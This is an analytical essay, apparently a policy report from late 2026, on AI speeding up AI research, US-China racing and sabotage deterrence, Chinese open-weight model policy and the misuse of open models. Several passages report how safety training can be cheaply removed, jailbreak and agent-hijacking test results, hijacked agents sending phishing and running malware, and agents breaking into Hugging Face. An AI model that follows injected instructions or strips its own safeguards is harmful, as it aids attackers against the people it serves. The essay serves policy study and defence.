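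According to The Decoder, the same GPT-5.6 Sol did the post-training of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, largely by itself and from a fairly vague prompt. One explanation for these results is that AI is now very good at applying known methods but still poor at inventing new ones. However, Epoch AI's result covers only one invention, and two newer models did better, though they already knew the method. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable.

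### What the speed-up implies for chips

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thinks the doubling is much more significant than it sounds (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from better methods as well as more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast.

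Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally:

speed of research = √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same compute, doing research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so one guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times. If these gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

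The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of chips would slow China. A laboratory with equally good researchers and a sixth of the experimental compute would work at √(1/6), or about 41%, of the leader's speed. If AI did all the research, the labour would need chips as well, and the laboratory would work at a sixth of the leader's speed. Copying would reduce this disadvantage, because the follower needn't rediscover what the leader has published or sells access to. But the formula shows how automated research could turn a lead in compute into a growing lead.

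Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first step now looks much stronger to him than it used to. A doubling of speed without a matching increase in compute rules out the view that compute was already a tight limit on the second step, but it could still become one later. He calls an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until AI is superintelligent, "far from inevitable".

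Davidson's doubt is a problem for supporters of chip controls. If experiments need a lot of compute, China's shortage of chips holds it back, but runaway progress in America is also less likely. If AI systems doing research can manage with few experiments, runaway progress is possible, but China could also do more with the chips it has. A lead in chips is most likely to be decisive if the compute needed for experiments falls between these extremes, or if the AI systems doing the research need enormous numbers of chips to run.

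### A race with a chance of disaster

Even a country that expects a lead to be decisive may not want to race for it if racing could destroy both sides. A simple game shows when it should. America and China each choose whether to pace their development or race, and the numbers say how good each outcome is for America and then for China:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
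| America races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If there is no danger, America does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if China paces, and 2 rather than 1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that if either country races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with 0. Racing alone then yields an average of 4(1−p). When p is above 1/4, this is less than the 3 each gets if both pace, so a country that expects its rival to pace should pace too. But if it expects its rival to race, it should still race, because it gets 2(1−p) by racing and only 1−p by pacing. Pacing alone would let its rival win without reducing the risk of disaster.

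How much trust a country needs depends on p. If it thinks its rival will pace with probability q, pacing pays 3q + (1−q)(1−p), and racing pays (1−p)(4q + 2(1−q)). Pacing is better when q is greater than (1−p)/3p:

| Chance of disaster | Racing alone pays | Trust needed before pacing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | 2.8 | 78% |
| 40% | 2.4 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% |

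If the chance of disaster is below one in four, trust doesn't help, because a government would do best to race even if it were certain that its rival would pace. An agreement would therefore need penalties, or a way to detect cheating early enough to respond. If each country could always match the other's decision to race, neither could get the payoff of 4 for racing alone, and pacing would be the better choice even with no danger of disaster.

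Trust can prevent a race only if both governments put the chance of disaster above one in four. Suppose Beijing puts it at 40% and Washington at 10%. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. If Beijing knows this, it will race too, even though it thinks the race is quite likely to end in disaster. Chinese and American scientists who persuade their own governments of the danger may therefore do as much for an agreement as diplomats who build goodwill.

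The threshold of 1/4 depends on the payoff of 4 for winning alone, which is a guess about how decisive a lead would be. If winning alone is worth W, pacing becomes the best response to pacing once p exceeds 1 − 3/W. Someone who agrees with Ding that a lead is worth little might set W at 3.2, which lowers the threshold to about 6%, while someone who thinks the winner will dominate the century might set it at 12, which raises the threshold to 75%. Politicians who tell the public that whoever wins AI wins everything are therefore making restraint harder to justify, even to people who accept that AI is dangerous.

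### When it is dangerous to know your rival

The game treats the chance of disaster as fixed, but developers can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this choice in its model, which Ding cites against Anthropic. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its AI works safely with probability s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between them. When µ is large, differences in capability affect who finishes first more than reductions in safety do.

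Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, full enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, full enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to cut corners to stay ahead. Compared with knowing only its own capability, knowing the rival's as well raises the risk in the last row but lowers it in the middle one, where enmity is lower and skill matters less.

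When both teams know everything, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, and so a 70% chance of disaster. This supports Anthropic's claim that a bigger lead leaves more room for caution. But halving the enmity would increase the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead. In this model, chip controls that lengthen America's lead but make China more hostile could leave the world no safer.

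The result about knowledge suggests that companies might make the race more dangerous if they publish their progress and keep racing. Pachocki accepted that OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where it stands, but published them because he hoped this would lead to shared safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with his own company's curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The teams in the model can't make agreements, however, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. Openness therefore makes much more sense as part of an agreement to slow down.

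### Deterrence by sabotage

A country might also hold back because its rival threatens to wreck its project. This idea is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI projects are easy to sabotage and that states already have the means, such as cyberattacks. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would have good reason to disable the project before it succeeded. Since both sides know this, neither should make such a bid. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, not calling for attacks on anyone.

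In the game, the threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If the chance of disaster is 10%, a level at which trust is useless, racing alone is worth 3.6 when nobody interferes. If a racer whose project is wrecked ends up with 1, a 24% chance of successful sabotage is enough to bring the value of racing alone below 3. The most attractive thing about the proposal is that the threat needn't be very reliable to work.

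That calculation assumes the victim accepts its loss. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is broadly sympathetic to deterrence, warns that the threats could escalate into war. It also doubts that they could stop AI development permanently, though they might delay the most advanced systems. A delay would still be useful to anyone who wants time for safety research.

Deterrence also requires each state to know what the other is doing and to recognise a bid for dominance. METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with its cooperation, and still would not have been surprised by a speed-up of either 1.3 or 3 times. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, with no obvious line between ordinary progress and a dash for superintelligence. It might wait too long for certainty, or attack a project that threatened nobody.

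Better security could make this worse. Amodei wants American laboratories to protect themselves against Chinese theft, and the same defences would keep out Chinese saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

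## Will China keep its models open?

Anyone who relies on China for open AI is assuming that its companies will keep publishing their best models. On 16 October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on AI models. Three weeks later Moonshot published the weights of its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but on 16 November Alibaba launched a new flagship without publishing its weights. Chinese laboratories will probably keep publishing strong models while they are behind and short of chips, but whether they will publish their best ones is much less certain.

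### Why companies give models away

Chinese companies publish weights partly to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic, and partly because they lack the chips to serve foreign customers, many of whom won't send their data to China anyway. They also gain from outside developers, who adapt the free models and write tools for them without pay. Meinhardt and colleagues add that researchers at these companies want credibility among their peers abroad, which open releases help them earn.

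Chinese companies that give their models away have to make money in other ways. *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, by the Fordham University law professor Chinmayi Sharma, describes how they do it (Sharma, 2026). Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to draw customers to its cloud business, whose AI revenue helps justify spending about $17 billion a year on infrastructure. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large companies that host the model to negotiate a separate agreement, and Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the model's release. DeepSeek, which has no large cloud business, has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. By March 2025, at least 72 local governments had built DeepSeek's models into their systems.

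Most of these reasons apply to a company that is behind. A Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips, a trusted name and the best model in the world would have the same reason as OpenAI to keep its weights private and sell access.

### What the state wants

Beijing has encouraged open-source AI since at least 2017, but its current policy mainly promotes the use of AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI+ Initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. The council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Freely available models help because a factory or hospital can adapt one without asking its developer. In *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a commission that advises the US Congress contrasts this emphasis on open development and rapid deployment with the American laboratories' bet on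 huge amounts of compute.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the initiative and prioritizes technological self-reliance. In its proposals for the plan, the Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Open models can also support this goal. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model with an unusual number format, which it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When it released its next major model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their products the same day. Developers abroad who build on such models may later buy the Chinese chips that run them best. Jensen Huang makes the same argument about CUDA and Nvidia's chips.

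Chinese officials also present openness as a contribution to the world. The AI+ document calls AI an international public good, and Chinese proposals on global governance promote "equal rights to develop and use AI". This language would make a sudden ban on open models embarrassing, but it doesn't oblige any company to publish its models.

The Chinese state didn't start the practice of releasing open models, either. Meinhardt and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that China's premier invited its founder to a symposium only after its V3 model had impressed AI researchers. They saw no guarantee that official support for open models would last.

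### Which flagships are closed

Alibaba's new flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion weights and runs only on Alibaba's own services. The company says it will soon release smaller models in the series, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights, returning to its earlier practice for the Max series after one exception. Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first Max model with public weights (*Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, Korean developers' forum, 2026). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) is therefore only partly right to present the release as a break with earlier Qwen flagships.

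Alibaba may have kept Qwen4-Max's weights private because the model is a good product to sell. On the company's internal test of office work, the average task cost $1.67, down from $4.43 with the previous model. If the weights were public, other cloud companies could offer the same savings.

ByteDance, which also has a large cloud, keeps its flagship Doubao models closed too. Some start-ups without a large cloud still publish their weights. Moonshot put those of its best model on Hugging Face, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), and Z.ai and DeepSeek also release theirs. This pattern is what we'd expect if companies open their models because they can't serve everyone themselves. But Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, even though it has a large cloud and its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed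 models.

Shareholders may make the start-ups less willing to release their weights for free. Z.ai has raised billions by selling shares, and Moonshot hopes to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Investors will want to know how a company earns money from something it gives away. Moonshot can answer that its paid revenue tripled after a free release. If that growth continues, investors may accept free weights as advertising, though they might still prefer to delay each release by several months.

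### What Beijing has restricted

The Chinese government restricted people and companies before it proposed restricting models. Some DeepSeek executives have reportedly faced travel restrictions. In January 2026 the commerce ministry opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore.

In the summer the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered open-weight models and some unreleased ones, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The Financial Times reported in July that China might also put limits on training data and foreign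 acquisitions, partly to stop the West from buying up its fastest-growing start-ups. Xi called for open source that same month, in Shanghai.

Anthropic's Mythos gave Beijing a new reason to be cautious about releasing models openly. State-aligned Chinese cybersecurity firms were asking for domestic models of the same class, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. If Beijing obtains such a strong hacking tool, it may not want its rivals to download it.

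The October proposal was milder than the July reports suggested. It would add 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of exports that China prohibits or restricts. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's explanation, and Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, added more detail a few days later:

| What a company wants to do | Treatment in the draft |
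|---|---|
| Serve foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface | No licence needed |
| Share technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publish a restricted model as open source | Automatic licence |
| Export a model trained on data the state classes as "important" | Restricted |
| Export a model trained on data the state classes as "core" | Prohibited |
| Export agent technology made for defence or critical infrastructure | Prohibited |

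The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). These rules could greatly affect open models, because a model that is very good at programming is usually also good at finding vulnerabilities. If officials apply the vulnerability rule to general-purpose models, it would affect the most capable ones first.

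Yuyuan Tantian gives some of the thresholds: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than two trillion weights, or a level of ability among the top ten in the world. It matters whether a model has to pass one of these or all of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, easily passes the size threshold. The computation threshold is much harder to reach. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token. Kimi has 104 billion active weights, so it would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, while Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025. Whether Kimi passes the ability threshold depends on the ranking, since it came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index but thirteenth on Agent Arena.

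The policy has not visibly stopped a release so far. Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October. DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, as Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. Moonshot published its flagship model while the rule was in force. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

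Still, a company would need a licence to publish a restricted model's weights but not to sell access to the model. Beijing's rules, like pressure from investors, therefore favour selling access over publishing weights. Officials could also stop granting licences automatically without rewriting the thresholds, much as Washington opened the Chinese market to the H200 in January 2026 by changing how it reviewed applications. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, though it wasn't doing so.

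### If the Party has to choose

Pessimists expect the Party to restrict open models whenever they threaten its control. They can point to the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020, when regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start. The Party accepted heavy losses for investors to discipline a successful private industry. Meinhardt and colleagues thought that a serious AI accident or a threat to national security could lead it to restrict open models just as quickly.

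For now, openness has few drawbacks for the Party. Chinese law already governs what chatbots may tell people in China, and the free models bring goodwill and customers abroad. Publishing the weights of a model that trails the best American ones also reveals little to Washington. If China took the lead, however, each release would share its advantage with the United States. Overtaking America may therefore be incompatible with continuing to publish its best work, though some people hope China will do both.

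Nobody can recall weights that are already public, and the draft rules don't require it, so a ban would stop only future models. Lambert's ranking puts Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October, between GLM 5.2, which was available by 1 July, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. By this rough measure, Western open models were about three months behind Chinese ones. If China stopped publishing tomorrow, users elsewhere would have to wait a few months for a Western model as good as the Chinese ones they already had.

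The later effects could be worse, because Meta and Reflection publish models partly to compete with free Chinese ones and might close theirs without that competition. How bad the effects would be depends on whether companies such as Nvidia, which benefits from free models no matter who makes them, would keep funding them.

### Censorship in the weights

Chinese developers censor models in two places, the app and the weights. They can add a filter to the app that deletes forbidden answers, but this doesn't affect anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model without the app. They can also train the model to refuse a question or give the official line, and anyone who downloads the weights gets that censorship too.

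In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that tests AI software, asked DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 questions on subjects the Party was likely to censor, such as Taiwan and the Cultural Revolution. The model refused to answer about 85% of them. Ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals, because most of their questions are about other subjects. Misleading answers are harder to notice than refusals, and in September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did.

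Retraining can remove much of this. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 subjects that the original avoided, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model on factual answers. Perplexity reported that, on a test of more than 1,000 examples, the new version answered freely and reasoned about as well as before.

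This method works only on subjects that somebody thinks to check. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that R1 normally wrote seriously insecure code in 19% of its tests, but in 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't show that DeepSeek intended this, and it may be an accidental result of political training. A bank that retrained the model to discuss Tiananmen Square honestly would have had no reason to test for this effect.

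These tests all used models from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Retraining has become harder for small organisations, since Kimi K3 has about four times as many weights as R1. Most people will use the model as Moonshot trained it, or trust a larger company to change it for them.

### The comparison with Huawei

Sharma argues that China is repeating what it did with telecoms equipment. Chinese state banks lent foreign governments money to buy from Huawei and ZTE, on terms Western companies couldn't match. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of such credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia then had over a decade of repayments and so little bargaining power that it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei.

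Removing such equipment is expensive even for a rich country. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to strip Chinese equipment from rural American networks. The approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and six years later the work was still unfinished. Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which China used a Huawei backdoor for state espionage. In her view, China gained power by becoming the supplier everyone had to go back to.

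The comparison fails for the weights themselves, as Sharma accepts, because a country keeps whatever it downloads. South-East Asian developers have built their main regional models on a mixture of American and Chinese ones to avoid depending on either. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days.

Her argument is stronger for the things a country needs besides the weights. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. If a country's tools, staff and retrained versions all depend on one Chinese family of models, Beijing can pressure it by delaying the next release.

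That dependence is still shallow. A ministry that can switch to an American model within three months is, in Sharma's words, "a shopper". She proposes that America offer poorer countries good open models with affordable compute and financing. This would help those countries whether or not she is right about China's intentions.

In Washington, the worry is about American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the practice, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They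 want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

"Years" seems too long an estimate for most companies. A start-up that reaches Kimi through a service such as OpenRouter can switch models in an afternoon. A large company that has retrained a Chinese model for dozens of products could well need a year or more to retrain a replacement and test each product again. Congress's annual defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon only 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models, though the Pentagon had presumably built much less on them than such a company would have.

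### Signs to watch

The final version of the export catalogue will show whether open-source licences remain automatic. The refusal of a licence may never become public, so a better sign is the time between a model's launch and the release of its weights, which was 11 days for Kimi K3. If Moonshot or DeepSeek starts taking months without explaining why, either officials or investors have probably intervened.

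Alibaba's smaller Qwen4 models will be weak evidence of whether China will keep its models open, because even American companies that keep their flagships closed publish small ones. The next flagships from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai will be much stronger evidence, especially if one of them is as good at hacking as Mythos. Beijing hasn't yet had to decide whether to let a Chinese company release such a model openly.

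Another sign will be whether laboratories keep publishing their best weights once they have enough chips. If Z.ai's new data centre lets the company serve foreign customers itself, it will have less need to let others host its models. If it still published its best weights, that would be good evidence that Chinese openness can outlast the chip shortage that encouraged it.

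## Do open weights spread danger along with access?

Since early November 2026, anyone has been able to download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 8 December UK AISI, the British testing institute, reported that the model was about as good at breaking into simulated company networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic keeps under tight control. Open weights therefore spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. It is much less clear how much harm they add to what criminals can already do with closed models, or whether one country could prevent that harm.

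### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists these options and points out that a developer permanently loses them when it publishes the weights. The developer can still release a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it.

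The safeguard that remains when weights are released is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that this kind of training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's abilities, which stay intact even when it refuses to use them. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 training examples can reverse those techniques too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for under $200.

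Kimi is 40 times that size, so retraining it costs far more. But only one group has to do it, because that group can then share the altered model with everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that most users have neither the skill nor the motive to alter a model. The risk it describes comes from a few highly motivated people, who can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

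Some control over very large models remains because most people use them through a hosting company, which can watch for misuse and ban customers. But renting enough chips to run a private copy of Kimi K3 costs about $38 an hour, which a criminal gang can easily afford.

### What the tests found

In the best-known safety test of a Chinese model, from September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that with the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

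CAISI also found that AI agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results don't show the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's own service. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. DeepSeek's poor result therefore probably comes more from how it trained its models than from publishing them.

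The 94% figure should worry a business that lets strangers talk to a DeepSeek chatbot. It matters less for deliberate misuse, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals and doesn't need a jailbreak. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) makes the same point about a later Chinese model. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open models, but anyone who hosts it can get around its safeguards. It also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

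An open model's capabilities are therefore a better guide to the danger than its refusals. In July 2026 UK AISI gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the tasks, and one from seven months earlier on the network attack. Each run of the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched.

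Later that month, Kimi K3 scored 32% on writing code that exploits flaws in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The best American models scored far higher, but UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

The December result for K3.1 Pro is more worrying. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives these numbers:

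| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company network | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | 1 success | None, though it came close |
| Zero Energy, the hardest network | None | None |

Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. The networks also had no human defenders, and UK AISI cautioned that success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. OpenAI's newest closed models have beaten Zero Energy, so Kimi was still behind the frontier.

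Even so, on this measure, Moonshot had already published a model in November that hacks like Mythos. It had looked as if Beijing still had to decide whether to let a Chinese company publish such a model.

Biological misuse could be worse than hacking, because a software company can send out a fix within days and nobody can do that for the human body. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology knowledge, where people averaged 22.6%, according to a Chinese summary on Huxiu (虎嗅网). This result is a reason for more testing, but it is weak evidence of danger by itself because answering questions well is far from helping someone make a virus.

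### Misuse so far

Attackers use open models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) describes attackers using programs that direct AI agents through a break-in. Security testers originally built these programs to check their clients' defences. Attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that run on a developer's servers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the most prominent of these programs was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

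The agency found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new. The AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also noisy, so defenders could easily detect them. The agency judged that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

This is reassuring for organisations that follow good practice, but many don't. A forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. The judgement also covers attacks from September to November, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights only in early November, so it provides little evidence about what attackers will do with models of that strength. The NCSC itself expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

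Nobody has shown how much of the rise is due to open weights. If every open model disappeared, some attackers would go to the illegal resellers. The public record probably understates the misuse of open models. Anthropic could tell senators about the Chinese state-sponsored attack with Claude Code because the attackers used its service. If they had run Kimi on their own machines, no company would have had a record of it.

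OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned in August that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with those models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the threat might be overstated, citing Kimi K3's failure to run code on any of its Chrome targets. That was a fair reading in the summer, but K3.1 Pro's results have since made Brockman's warning look much more reasonable.

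### The case that openness makes people safer

When OpenAI's agents, which ran on a closed American model, attacked Hugging Face, the company's staff first turned to closed commercial models to work out what had happened. Those models' safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the analysis. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own hardware. With the model's help, staff examined more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and contained the attack, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

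Supporters of open weights used the case to argue that defenders need strong models they can inspect, alter and run without anyone's permission. Their open letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models.

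The signatories also think secrecy is dangerous. Thieves can steal a closed model, and it can fail in ways outsiders can't see. If a few companies hold all the best models, each becomes a single point of failure, and critical technology depends on their decisions. Open weights let many more researchers look for flaws. UK AISI, which has no models to sell, supports this last point, since some of its safety research requires access to weights.

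According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not sign. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. They plan to use open tools to find and fix software flaws together. Microsoft contributed a system in which AI agents look for bugs, debate them and prove which ones attackers could exploit. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the founding members.

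Many of these companies profit from free models, but the Hugging Face case does support their argument. Still, developers of closed models could fix the problem in that case by verifying who the defenders are and relaxing the safeguards for them. Most of what the alliance's members have contributed is software that surrounds a model, which they could share without anyone publishing frontier weights.

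*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that closed models share the weakness that critics emphasise. Many companies let customers retrain a closed model through an online service, and researchers have used such services to remove safeguards. But a company can screen the training data or shut the service down, while Moonshot can do neither for a model on someone else's computer.

Amodei told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", partly because nobody could revoke access to it. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian replies that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei feared were never customers. But the hackers who used Claude Code were Anthropic's customers. Krikorian is still right that Anthropic can't cut off someone using DeepSeek.

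### Delays, thresholds and tests

Developers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It later published them. The delay was voluntary, so evidently not all Chinese developers ignore the danger.

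Delaying a release to strengthen the model's refusals achieves little, since anyone can train them away afterwards. A delay is more useful if defenders use the same model to repair software in the meantime. The Firefox developers' experience with Mythos suggests that even a month or two could help a lot. Two weeks is probably too short, because users also have to install the repairs.

A second approach is to publish only models below some level of danger. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government prepare to act if models became more capable. They have since, but a threshold is hard to set. If officials ask whether a new model is much more dangerous than those already available, every release can pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, and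 after ten releases the total increase may be disastrous. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but it stops making sense once somebody abroad has published a model above it.

Both approaches depend on testing before release. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and days before its weights were due. Neither body had the power to stop the release. For GLM-5.2, CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after the weights came out, and UK AISI's results for K3.1 Pro came about a month after that model's weights. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, which would require much faster tests or access to the model beforehand.

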